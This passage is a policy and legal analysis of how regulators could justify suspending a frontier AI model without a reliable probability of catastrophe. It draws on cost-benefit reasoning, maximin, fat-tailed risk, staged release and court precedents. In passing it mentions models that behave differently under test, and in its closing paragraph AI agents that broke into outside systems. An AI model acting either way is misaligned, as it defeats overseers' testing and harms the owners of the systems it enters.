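Someone still has to judge whether the required reduction is plausible. The June suspension lasted 18 days, and a reduction of 1 in 4,300 over 18 days corresponds to a yearly risk of about 1 in 215. The biosecurity experts surveyed in 2025 implied that AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. That is about 1 in 1,700 over 18 days, and avoiding it would be worth roughly $590 million if the epidemic killed 100,000 people. Suspending one model would not be worth $2.3 billion even if all of that risk came from it, but would be worth $130 million if the model accounted for more than about a fifth of the risk.

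The experts' figure may be badly wrong, but the exercise shows which facts would change the decision. In this case, those facts are how much the suspension really cost and what share of the danger came from this model. That share changes over time. As Sytsma (2026) points out in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, an AI capability tends to become cheaper to reproduce once someone has demonstrated it, so more people can obtain it elsewhere and each further month of refusal removes less risk.

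A refusal may not remove the whole danger, even at first. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts in early 2025 to assess eleven categories of measures against AI catastrophes. The experts had limited optimism that the measures were feasible.

### The airport scanner rule

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US airline passengers, has used break-even analysis for a danger whose probability it could not estimate. In 2010 it began making body scanners its main check for explosives hidden under clothing. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 2011 that the agency should have published a proposed rule and taken comments first. TSA did so in 2013 and issued the final rule in 2016.

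TSA could count the cost of the scanners and staff, but it had no reliable figure for how often terrorists would try to carry a bomb through a checkpoint. So it compared the cost with the losses from a successful attack to calculate how often the scanners would have to prevent one to pay for themselves. It could point to a recent attempt on Christmas Day 2009, when a passenger tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with explosives in his underwear.

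Mark Stewart and John Mueller, two academics who study counter-terrorism spending, had done a similar calculation in 2011, with an unfavourable result. They put the cost of the scanners at $1.2 billion a year and the loss from a downed airliner at between $2 billion and $50 billion. Because other defences already stopped many attacks, they assumed that scanners would lower the remaining risk by only 5 to 10 per cent. The scanners would be worth their cost only if, on average, more than one attack every two years originated at American airports. No bomber had brought down an airliner leaving an American airport since 2001. Most of the gap between this result and a favourable one comes from the assumption about how much the scanners add to other defences. Officials refusing one AI model among several would likewise have to guess how much the refusal adds to other defences.

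The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, challenged the rule in court. It argued that some travellers would drive to avoid the scanners and that TSA had left out the resulting deaths, since driving is more dangerous than flying. The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge in 2017, although TSA had not estimated how likely an attack was.

The ruling is good evidence that an American agency can regulate a rare catastrophe without giving its probability, but refusing a frontier model would be harder to defend. Taxpayers paid for the scanners and millions of travellers each lost a little time, whereas a developer would lose its main product and could afford to contest every assumption. An AI regulator also could not cite a near miss as clear as the Detroit bomb. A developer could adapt the argument about driving, too, and claim that customers who lost its model would move to a less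 safe one.

### Accidents smaller than a catastrophe

In October 2025, Brian Jackson and David Frelinger of RAND, a research institute, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*. RAND says the report explores what would have to be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating or responding to AI risks to justify the costs. It covers a wider range of harms than the American bills do. Jackson writes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that he and Frelinger used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to construct plausible AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more.

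In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and the insurer Parametrix estimated the direct loss to America's largest companies at about $5.4 billion. A refusal that cost $2.3 billion would have to lower the chance of a similar AI incident by 43 percentage points to justify its cost, while one that cost $130 million would have to lower it by 2.4 points. Failures of this kind happen often enough for insurers to price them, so an official could use data to defend an estimate of their probability.

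Jackson also argues that accidents in complex systems may become a regular consequence of using AI, and that enough of them could make the technology's net benefit negative without any catastrophe. By that reasoning, preventing twenty-three incidents of $100 million each would justify a refusal that lost $2.3 billion. But the FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers only single incidents above $1 billion or 50 casualties, so it excludes many of the harms that would be easiest to include in a cost-benefit analysis.

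His preferred remedy is resilience, meaning better preparation to withstand and recover from AI failures. This affects a break-even calculation because the benefit of a refusal includes only the harm it would prevent that cheaper measures would not. If backup systems costing $50 million would halve the loss from an incident, a refusal would have to reduce the probability of an incident by twice as much to break even.

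### Choosing the least bad worst case

Other decision rules do not need a probability. The best known is maximin, under which an official picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If the worst result of releasing a model is a million deaths and the worst result of refusing it is a loss of $2.3 billion, maximin favours refusal, whether the chance of the deaths is one in ten or one in ten billion.

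Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, defends this approach for AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that governments should not restrict AI on the basis of unreliable estimates of extinction risk. He points out that governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. In his view, regulating a new technology that creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe is better than waiting until its costs and benefits can be measured. This argument is appealing because the losses from a refusal are limited and recoverable, while those from a catastrophe may be neither.

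Tokson relies on a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or an equivalent outcome at 10 per cent or more. The large survey of AI researchers published in 2024 only partly supports this, because the share who gave at least 10 per cent ranged from 38 to 51 per cent depending on how the question was worded. He also argues that experts can estimate the risk by breaking it into parts, such as the chance that developers build an AI more capable than people and the chance that its goals conflict with theirs, and multiplying the results. If that works, officials can use a rough probability in an ordinary cost-benefit calculation instead of relying on maximin, and even a 1 per cent risk would justify very costly precautions.

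The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, thinks maximin is generally a terrible rule for regulators but allows exceptions. In a 2020 article he accepted that it may make sense where officials truly cannot assign probabilities and the worst case is very bad. He wrote that the difficulty comes when removing the danger is very expensive or gives up very large gains. He also described "miracles", outcomes with a small or unknown chance of an extraordinary benefit, as the mirror image of worst cases. Maximin leaves them out because it compares options only by their worst cases.

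*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) uses an example to show how maximin can make a regulator give up large benefits. A new heart drug has passed its trials and will probably save thousands of lives, but experts see a 0.001 per cent chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger to millions of people. A regulator who follows maximin has to reject the drug. The same reasoning would lead regulators to reject almost every useful medicine, because no trial can rule out every danger.

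Maximin can also fail to give an answer. Refusing a frontier model may leave a hospital network open to an attack that the model would have helped prevent, or delay a vaccine during a pandemic. If an official accepts that a million people could die either way, the worst cases are equal. Phillips-Robins adds that no policy against pandemics eliminates the worst case, so the rule can't rank the policies.

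A refusal in the middle of such a dispute could still be right if the catastrophe is much more likely on one side than on the other, but that judgment depends on probabilities. Tokson's word "nontrivial" raises the same difficulty, because an official has to decide which risks are large enough to trigger the rule. Tokson concedes that regulation would be unjustified if policymakers estimated that AI's uncertain benefits probably outweighed its uncertain harms. That makes his position closer to a cost-benefit test with a low standard of proof than to strict maximin.

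### Is there always a probability?

Phillips-Robins goes further and says that officials always have a probability. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of some events, such as a European war. Milton Friedman replied that people behave as if they assigned a probability to everything. Someone who takes the subway to work must think a terrorist attack that morning very unlikely, even if they refuse to say how unlikely.

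A related argument, the Dutch book, shows that someone whose probabilities don't add up to one can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose an official pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a model causes a disaster, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.20 and together always pay exactly $1, so the official loses 20 cents either way. The official could avoid the loss by refusing to bet. Phillips-Robins answers that a regulator cannot refuse, because doing nothing about a model is also a decision.

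This argument shows that either decision implies a belief about the risk, but not that the official has good grounds for that belief. Suspending a model at a cost of $2.3 billion to avoid a million deaths implies a belief that the suspension lowers the risk by at least 1 in 4,300, and leaving the model on sale implies a belief that the reduction is smaller. If the evidence is consistent with any figure from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, both choices are defensible and the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

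### When the worst outcomes dominate the average

A more mathematical argument for caution depends on how the risk is distributed. In a bell-shaped distribution, such as adult heights, extreme values are so rare that they hardly affect the average, but in a fat-tailed one they are much more common. Phillips-Robins notes that American shares fell 26.4 per cent in their worst month between 1871 and 2021, whereas the expected worst fall under a bell curve with the same average and spread would be about 15 per cent. Deaths from pandemics and wars are also fat-tailed, and the largest events account for most of the total.

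The probabilities assigned to the largest disasters determine how much of a refusal's benefit comes from disasters that nobody has seen. Suppose a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people, and that each disaster ten times as large is one-fifth as likely. The first adds one expected death, the next two, then four, then eight. An analyst who stops at disasters that kill a million people gets 15 expected deaths, worth $150 million, and would reject a refusal that costs $300 million. Continuing to a billion deaths adds only disasters for which there is no evidence, but it raises the total to 127 expected deaths, worth $1.27 billion, and the refusal easily passes.

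Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, showed in 2009 that this problem can break cost-benefit analysis. His dismal theorem combines two assumptions. The first is that an extra dollar is worth more to people as they become poorer, and in the standard formula its value rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero. With a common choice of numbers, someone living on a hundredth of today's consumption values an extra dollar 10,000 times as much. The second is that people know about a new danger only from limited data, which leaves a fat tail of very bad outcomes. Weitzman then asked how much people today should give up to be sure of one extra dollar in that uncertain future. If each further hundredfold fall in consumption is less than 10,000 times rarer than the last, each adds more to the expected value of that dollar than the one before, and the total is infinite. By that reasoning,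 society should give up almost all its income now to protect itself.

Weitzman was writing about climate change, but his assumption about limited data suits frontier AI at least as well. He argues that a lack of data on a catastrophe makes the worst outcomes probable enough to dominate a cost-benefit calculation, whereas an agency that lacks the data tends to leave the catastrophe out.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the value of extra consumption has to rise without limit as consumption nears zero. The second condition implies that people would pay any amount to avoid even the smallest chance of losing everything. People don't behave that way, and governments spend only modest sums on watching for asteroids. Nordhaus also argued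 that societies can learn about a danger and change course before the worst happens, which removes part of the tail.

Nordhaus refuted the infinite answer, and Weitzman later accepted that the loss must have some limit. But the result still depends on where an analyst sets that limit, as it did in the example that stopped at a million deaths. Phillips-Robins concludes that such numbers suggest a direction but do not settle a policy. Fat tails give a regulator good reason to reject an analysis that considers only a disaster just above the legal threshold, but they do not support any particular figure for the benefit of refusing a model.

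If a harm is large enough, even a tiny chance of it can also justify almost any precaution. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner gave $600 trillion as a minimum estimate of the cost of human extinction. At that figure, a refusal that costs $2.3 billion passes a cost-benefit test if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 260,000. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of creating matter that would destroy the Earth, and the same reasoning might have closed them. Philosophers call this reasoning fanaticism. An official who accepts it could refuse every frontier model, because no one can rule out a risk that small.

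Ignoring low probabilities creates its own problem. Most people would prefer a 99.999 per cent chance of saving a million lives to the certainty of saving one. They would also accept a slightly lower chance of saving many more. After enough of these trades, they are left with a tiny chance of saving an enormous number, and it is hard to say which trade they should have refused.

Phillips-Robins proposes giving extravagant claims less weight. Suppose most precautions save about a hundred lives or fewer, and the margin of error on an estimate for a new one is as large as the estimate itself. On a simple bell-curve model, an official should expect a precaution claimed to save 100 lives to save about 50, one claimed to save 1,000 to save about 10, and one claimed to save 10,000 to save only one. But this calculation assumes that very large effects are as rare as a bell curve implies, which is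 not true of pandemics and wars. The official should discount large claims about such fat-tailed disasters much less.

He also recommended that officials explain plausibly, in words, how a policy would prevent a disaster whenever the numbers rely on a tiny chance of an enormous harm. For a frontier model, officials might describe the steps in producing a weapon that testers had seen the model help with. He wanted OMB to add such guidance to Circular A-4, but the 2003 version now in force does not include it.

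### What waiting is worth

Waiting has value when a decision is hard to undo and better information is on the way. Economists have developed this idea since the 1970s, partly from disputes over whether to dam wild rivers. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits over its life, but there is a one in ten chance that it is dangerous and would cause a loss of $50 billion. Releasing it now has an expected value of $5 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Now suppose three months of testing would reveal whether it is dangerous, at a cost of $300 million in delayed benefits. Waiting then has an expected value of $8.7 billion, because the developer releases the model only if it is safe.

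The argument's weakness is that it depends on how well the tests work. In the same example, each dangerous model that testers catch saves $40 billion, which is the $50 billion loss minus the model's benefits. The delay is therefore worth its cost only if the tests would catch at least 7.5 per cent of dangerous models. That is a low bar, but a regulator with no plan for using the delay would not meet it, and it is harder to meet when models behave differently under test. False alarms would also raise the cost.

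It also matters how hard each decision is to undo. Nobody can recall a model once a developer has published it for anyone to download. A developer that offers a model only through its own service can withdraw access within hours, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't reverse what users have already done with it. A refusal can also cause permanent losses, such as the death of a patient who would otherwise have been treated sooner. Sunstein has made this point about environmental rules, which can destroy something irreplaceable just as the dangers they address can.

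Circular A-4 recognises the value of waiting, but it assumes that the regulator is the one taking the irreversible step. If time will reduce uncertainty, it tells agencies to count the chance to delay a decision as a benefit and the loss of that chance as a cost of acting immediately. The passage is aimed at rules that force firms to spend money they cannot get back. An opponent of a suspension could use it to argue that officials should study the model for longer while it stays on sale. But the circular also tells agencies to analyse the harm that delay could do. A regulator could answer that a short suspension preserves the option to release the model, while leaving it on sale may remove the option to prevent a disaster.

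Economists who have modelled AI disagree about delaying adoption because they make different assumptions about how society learns about the risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) contrasts two papers from 2024. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assumed that society learns about the risk of disaster simply as time passes, which favours slower adoption. Joshua Gans assumed that society learns by using the technology, which can favour faster adoption if adoption can be reversed.

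### Staged release as a way to buy information

Staged release is meant to allow learning from use while exposing fewer people to the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues analyse it with a two-period model. In the first period, the regulator either allows full release or limits the AI system to a test group. In the second, the regulator sees the results and either approves the system for everyone or withdraws it.

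In the first period, the regulator compares costs and benefits for each user. It allows full release if the system's value to one more user, minus the expected harm to that user, is at least as large as the expected harm to everyone else from that user's access. Otherwise, it sets a test group whose size depends on how much society expects to gain later from what society learns, compared with the expected net loss from each early user.

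Suppose the population is 100 million, a test on a million users would certainly reveal the danger, and the chance of revealing it rises with the square root of the group's size. If the expected later gain per person is a hundredth of the loss from each early user, the best test group is 250,000 people, which has a 50% chance of revealing the danger. If the loss from each early user doubles and the later gain stays the same, the best group shrinks to 62,500 people and the chance falls to 25%.

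In this model, the regulator never refuses a system outright in the first period if release can be reversed. A small test is always worthwhile because the first few users provide so much information at so little risk. If release cannot be reversed, the regulator learns too late to act on the information, so it must approve or forbid the system by comparing expected benefits with expected harms. It cannot make that comparison reliably without a reliable estimate of the harm.

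Guerreiro and colleagues also compare this approach with taxing developers for the harm they cause. A developer who is too optimistic expects a small tax bill and releases too much. A tax based on expected harm would have to be adjusted for each developer's private beliefs, which the regulator cannot see and developers have reason to misstate. Limits on release and a later approval decision work without that knowledge. Part of this advantage comes from the paper's assumption that developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator, and from its use of the regulator's beliefs to judge every outcome. If officials overestimate the danger, their controls would produce false refusals. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

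The economists cite Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing as a real example of a developer restricting release to learn. A programme like this shows what a model does for trusted users, but most of the danger comes from other users. Even a random sample of users is likely to miss rare misuse. If one person in a million would use a model to plan an attack, a random group of 10,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of including one. And if nothing goes wrong in that group, the true rate of serious incidents could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 incidents among 100 million users.

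Staged release therefore works best for harms that are fairly common or that testers can provoke, for example by paying experts to attack the safeguards. It is least useful for a catastrophe that a single user could cause once. Even then, a regulator under a cost test can justify a staged release with a smaller reduction in risk than a permanent refusal would need. In the example of a model worth $1.5 billion more to its users than the alternatives, a permanent refusal has to lower the chance of a million deaths by at least 1 in 6,700 to pass the test. A three-month limit that forgoes $300 million has to lower it by only 1 in 33,000, before counting the value of anything the testers find.

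## What courts require of a regulator that cannot quantify

An official who limits or refuses a model without a reliable figure for the risk may have to defend that decision in court. American judges usually apply the arbitrary-and-capricious standard from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. They can uphold a decision they think unwise if officials stayed within the statute, considered the relevant factors and gave reasons that connect the evidence to the decision.

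Judges consider only the reasons that officials gave when they acted. If a department refuses a model because of a cyberattack risk and later finds evidence about biological weapons, its lawyers cannot use the new evidence to defend the refusal.

A regulator that loses in court because it explained its decision poorly can usually reach the same result again with a better explanation. A company in a slow-changing industry may therefore gain little from winning. But a developer can earn most of the money from a frontier model while officials rewrite their reasons, so a developer that wins on a flaw in the explanation may in practice win the whole case. Judges sometimes prevent this by leaving a flawed decision in force while the agency repairs it.

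### Benzene and the duty to find a significant risk

The leading case for demanding more from regulators concerned benzene, a chemical in petrol and solvents that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had no direct evidence of leukaemia at 10 parts per million. Under its policy, OSHA presumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and then set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. An industry witness calculated that the stricter limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected the calculation and said nobody could quantify the benefits precisely.

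The U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's limit on benzene exposure in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the Benzene case. Four justices held that OSHA could set a standard only after finding that workers faced a "significant" risk. Three of them added that OSHA had to show such a risk was more likely than not. A fifth justice voted against the limit because he thought Congress had given the agency too much power. The other four would have upheld it.

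Justice Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, denied that this would stop OSHA from regulating cancer risks. He said the finding was "not a mathematical straitjacket" and the agency had no duty to calculate an exact probability. It could also use cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported, even if that meant erring towards too much protection. Justice Powell wrote separately that when no known method gives a reasonable estimate, the agency may rely on the weight of expert opinion. He would also have required a reasonable relationship between a standard's costs and its benefits.

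The ruling left the agency to decide, for the most part, how large a risk is significant, and that choice can settle a case. In the hypothetical laboratory trial with 40 novices, the group with the model did better by 15 percentage points. That leaves about a 37 per cent chance that the model exceeds a 20-point limit, so the regulator fails to show that this is "more likely than not". With a 10-point limit, the same trial would give about a 63 per cent chance, which is enough. The regulator would still need experts to explain how laboratory help of that size leads to deaths.

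A rule that presumed every model above 10^26 training operations dangerous until its developer proved otherwise would resemble OSHA's cancer policy, and it would probably fail if officials created the presumption themselves. Congress can create such a presumption, and Stevens pointed out that it had done so for pesticides, whose makers must establish that their products remain safe.

OSHA adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, this time with a risk estimate. It calculated that exposure to 10 parts per million over a working life would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. The industry's low figure had therefore been unreliable, and workers waited nine years for the stricter limit. Legal Planet's *Climate Change versus the Benzene Case* (2009), a commentary on climate regulation, warned that a demand for numbers can leave agencies to choose between doing nothing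 and overstating their certainty. OSHA had decades of data on exposed workers to draw on, and an AI regulator would have no equivalent.

### Costs ignored and benefits close to nothing

The D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal agencies, went further in *Business Roundtable v. SEC*. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had required companies to include some shareholders' board candidates in the voting materials they send out. Its statutes oblige it to consider a rule's effect on efficiency, competition and capital formation. Judge Ginsburg's opinion (2011) struck down the rule. The court found that the SEC had "inconsistently and opportunistically framed the costs and benefits", and had failed to quantify some costs or explain why it could not (Justia, *Business Roundtable, et al. v. SEC*, 2011). For example, when the SEC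 described the rule's benefits it assumed that shareholders would use the rule often, but when it estimated the costs it assumed they would seldom use it.

A regulator refusing an AI model would make the same mistake if it assumed, without evidence, that customers could easily replace the model but criminals could not. Scholars have criticised the ruling as far more intrusive than ordinary review. It also rests partly on duties specific to the SEC, which would not apply to an order under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act.

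Officials can also lose in court by refusing to consider cost. The Clean Air Act allows the EPA to regulate toxic emissions from power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary". The EPA decided that cost was irrelevant to that finding. Its own analysis put the cost at $9.6 billion a year and the benefits it could quantify from cutting those emissions at only $4 million to $6 million. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), five U.S. Supreme Court justices held that it was unreasonable to read "appropriate" as excluding cost. They did not require the agency to put a money value on every advantage and disadvantage, and they let it decide how to account for cost.

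The EPA had also estimated that the rule would reduce other pollution, which raised the quantified benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year. The majority refused to consider that estimate because the EPA had not relied on it when it decided to regulate. The agency added a finding on cost in 2016 and kept the rule.

*Michigan* helps a developer where a statute uses a broad word such as "appropriate". The Court distinguished *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), in which the statute required the EPA to set air quality standards that protect public health and the justices refused to read cost considerations into it. The test in Section 8 is whether a model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", which is closer to the wording in *Whitman*, so a court would probably not require the Secretary of Commerce to weigh lost sales. A developer could still argue that the Secretary must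 give some attention to cost, because the word "may" leaves the Secretary free not to act. The argument would be stronger if the cost were itself a danger, such as a hospital losing the tool that protects its network, because the *Michigan* majority counted harm to health as a cost.

Judge Elrod's 2023 opinion for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* shows how a court treats a rule whose benefits are vague and small. The Commerce Department had ordered charter-boat owners in the Gulf of Mexico to install devices that report their position at least hourly. A device cost $3,000, plus $40 to $75 a month, or 13 to 15 per cent of a typical owner's net income of about $26,000 in the first year. Owners also lost their privacy at sea. Charter boats accounted for about 0.2 per cent of fishing in the Gulf. Their captains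 already had to report their trips, and the government could not name one false report.

The court struck down the requirement on several grounds. Two of the three judges held that measures Congress allows only if "necessary and appropriate" must have benefits that reasonably outweigh their costs, and that the benefits here were close to zero. On that view, a developer would have a good case against a refusal if a rival's model offered the same dangerous help. In such a case, Anthropic's claim in June that GPT-5.5 had similar abilities would matter more than any estimate of Anthropic's losses.

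Judge Elrod accepted that a rule's cost is not unreasonable if the rule "alleviates a grave danger". She took that phrase from a 1984 case in which the Fifth Circuit blocked an emergency limit on asbestos. OSHA estimated that the limit would save 80 lives in six months, but the judges found the estimate too uncertain. A regulator in the Fifth Circuit would therefore need evidence that the danger is grave.

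### Baltimore Gas, vapes and a railway in Utah

The deferential cases begin with *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume, when they considered a new power plant, that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment, although nobody had built a permanent store. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption. The commission had disclosed the uncertainty and explained why it did not think the risk should affect individual licences. Justice O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

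That sentence would help a regulator who predicts that a model is safe as much as one who predicts that it is dangerous. The challenger in *Baltimore Gas* was an environmental group that wanted more caution, and it lost because the Court deferred to the agency.

The closest precedent for refusing a model is *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), a case about flavoured e-cigarette liquids. Under a 2009 law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse a new tobacco product unless its maker shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The test weighs how much a product helps adult smokers who want to quit against the risk that it attracts young people. The FDA refused the liquids because their makers had not shown enough benefit. *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, a commentary by the law firm Carlton Fields, describes the denials as boilerplate,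 issued for millions of products.

The Fifth Circuit ruled against the FDA, finding that the agency had told vape makers they probably would not need long-term studies and then refused their products for lacking such evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling. Justice Alito accepted that the agency had been working out its position and had not contradicted its guidance. Justice Sotomayor thought the FDA had simply been flexible about the form of the evidence while keeping to its statutory duty, according to *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* (Howe, 2025).

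The FDA did not have to calculate how many teenagers would become addicted to any one liquid. The makers had to prove their case, and weak evidence counted against them. A developer that applied for a licence under a similar law would lose on the invented trial even if the regulator had no estimate of its own. Under the same ruling, officials who fear that early guidance on test methods will bind them can publish it as provisional, provided that they acknowledge and explain any later change.

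The FDA did not win on every point, because it had not read the makers' marketing plans, which described how they would keep the products from young people. The justices sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider whether that mattered. An AI regulator that ignored a developer's proposed safeguards would run the same risk.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned how far officials must trace the effects of a decision. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah to carry crude oil, after an environmental study of some 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit faulted the study for neglecting the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It told judges to give agencies substantial deference on the depth and breadth of environmental studies, and held that a gap in a study does not necessarily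 invalidate the decision.

The law in that case only requires agencies to study environmental effects, so the ruling may not extend to every kind of analysis. If judges took the same approach to a refusal, officials could leave out speculative losses, such as a medicine the model might have helped discover. Officials who approved a model could likewise leave out what a terrorist might do with it.

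### What Loper Bright changed

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, so judges now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court would interpret "imminent" and "adequate evidence" for itself, and the Secretary could not count on a broad reading.

The Court left deference on facts and policy in place. Once a judge has settled what "imminent" means, the court still reviews deferentially the Secretary's conclusion that a particular model meets the test. Congress can also give officials discretion through flexible words such as "appropriate", an example the justices cited, quoting *Michigan*. A word that gives officials discretion may therefore also require them to consider cost.

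### What separates the cases

| Case | Decision under review | Who sued | What had no figure | How officials dealt with that | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene (1980) | Rule limiting exposure | Industry | Deaths at the old limit | Presumed that any exposure was unsafe | Struck down |
| *Baltimore Gas* (1983) | Rule for nuclear licences | Environmental group | Leaks from future waste stores | Disclosed the uncertainty and explained the assumption | Upheld |
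| *Business Roundtable* (2011) | Rule on company elections | Business groups | Some of companies' costs | Did not explain the lack of an estimate | Struck down |
| *Michigan* (2015) | Rule on power plants | States and industry | Most benefits of cutting toxic emissions | Treated cost as irrelevant | Sent back |
| *Mexican Gulf* (2023) | Rule on tracking devices | Boat owners | Benefit of the tracking data | Pointed to general aims | Struck down |
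| *Wages and White Lion* (2025) | Refusals of individual products | Makers | Net effect on public health | Relied on the makers' duty to prove it | Ruling against the FDA overturned; one issue sent back |
| *Seven County* (2025) | Approval of one railway | A county and environmental groups | Effects of extra drilling and refining | Explained why the study stopped short of them | Upheld |

The burden of proof makes the clearest difference. Where the law made the agency justify a restriction, a gap in the evidence counted against the agency, but in *Wages and White Lion* it counted against the makers.

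Judges look to the statute's wording to decide whether cost matters. Courts have been strictest where Congress wrote a cost test into the law, as in the asbestos case *Corrosion Proof Fittings*. Officials may usually leave costs out of their decision if the law names only a danger.

An agency that carries the burden can meet it by explaining its reasoning when it cannot quantify. The nuclear commission and the EPA both lacked important figures, but the commission disclosed its uncertainty and defended its assumption, while the EPA declared one side of the cost-benefit comparison irrelevant. The D.C. Circuit also accepted a reasoned explanation in place of a probability when it upheld the airport scanner rule in 2017.

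The difference between a rule and an individual decision matters less than the table suggests. All the agencies that lost were defending rules, and both individual decisions fared well, but the government successfully defended a rule in *Baltimore Gas*. A judge has less to criticise in an individual decision because the law seldom requires an economic analysis for it. But an individual decision names one company, so officials may be asked why they chose that company.

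The seven cases in the table offer little reassurance to an official who wants to suspend a popular model and carries the burden of proof. In two of the three deferential cases, the government had allowed something and the challengers wanted more caution. In the third, *Wages and White Lion*, the justices deferred to officials who kept a product off the market, but Congress had put the burden of proof on the maker. Because the seven cases were chosen for their importance, they cannot show how often regulators win.

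### Rulings on AI

No reported ruling by early December 2026 concerned an order taking a frontier model off the market. The June directive to Anthropic produced none.

The most closely related rulings concern the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the label, finding that it was probably arbitrary and probably punished the company for its public statements. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend a parallel designation under another statute while it considered the case. Both cases concern government purchasing, and neither decision was final. But the San Francisco ruling shows that a judge may doubt a security claim when the surrounding events suggest another motive.

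The FRONTIER Act would allow a developer to bring only constitutional claims against a provisional order. In response to such a claim, the government could cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, although nobody had estimated the probability that Americans' data would be misused. The justices accepted that lawmakers may have to act on forecasts without complete evidence. But Congress had passed that law after long debate, and a judge might give less credit to a letter from one official.

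### British and European review

British judges can quash a decision that is unlawful, unfair or irrational. A decision is irrational if no reasonable official could have reached it or if the reasoning contains a serious flaw. Judges defer considerably to specialist regulators on scientific predictions. None of these rules requires a regulator to put a figure on the risk.

British courts review a decision more closely when a human right is at stake, using a proportionality test much like the EU's. The right to property protects companies as well as people. An existing licence or business usually counts as property, but the hope of a first licence usually does not. A developer could therefore demand closer review if officials suspended its model than if they rejected its application.

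*Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013) is the British case most like a model suspension. In 2009 the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with one Iranian bank, which it suspected of helping to finance nuclear work. The Supreme Court accepted the aim but quashed the order because other banks posed the same risk that their services might help weapons programmes, and ministers had not explained why they singled out this one. They had also given the bank no chance to respond beforehand. The bank then claimed more than £1 billion in damages, and the government settled in 2019. A developer whose model was suspended while equally capable rivals stayed on sale would cite this case first.

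The courts can accept a regulator's science and still find that a restriction places too heavy a burden on one person. In *R (Mott) v Environment Agency* (2018), the agency had cut a fisherman's permitted salmon catch from an average of about 600 a year to around 24. The Court of Appeal upheld the scientific basis for the limits, but the Supreme Court held that imposing them without compensation breached his property rights. Judges would be less sympathetic to a company worth hundreds of billions of pounds, but a developer could still cite the case to seek compensation during a long suspension.

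The European judgment in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) concerns withdrawing permission under scientific uncertainty. Farmers fed animals the antibiotic virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced, to make them grow faster. Governments feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make a related human medicine less effective. The EU's own scientific committee concluded that the evidence did not justify a ban. EU ministers withdrew the authorisation anyway, and Pfizer sued.

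The court upheld the withdrawal and explained how much evidence such a decision needs. Officials may not act on a purely hypothetical risk or on conjecture that no science supports, but they need not wait until the danger is proven or people fall ill. They must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, then make a political judgement about what level of risk society should accept. They may reject their advisers' conclusion if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The court would intervene only for a manifest error, a misuse of power or a clear excess of discretion.

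Two months later, in *Artegodan v Commission*, the same court annulled the Commission's withdrawal of several slimming drugs. The authorities had no new data on the drugs, only a changed view of what counts as good evidence, and the court did not think that was enough to withdraw products already on sale. If the European Commission wanted to restrict a model under Article 93 of the AI Act, it would be safest citing a new test result or incident. A company's admission that its agents had broken into outside systems would qualify, but a general change in attitudes toward AI probably would not.

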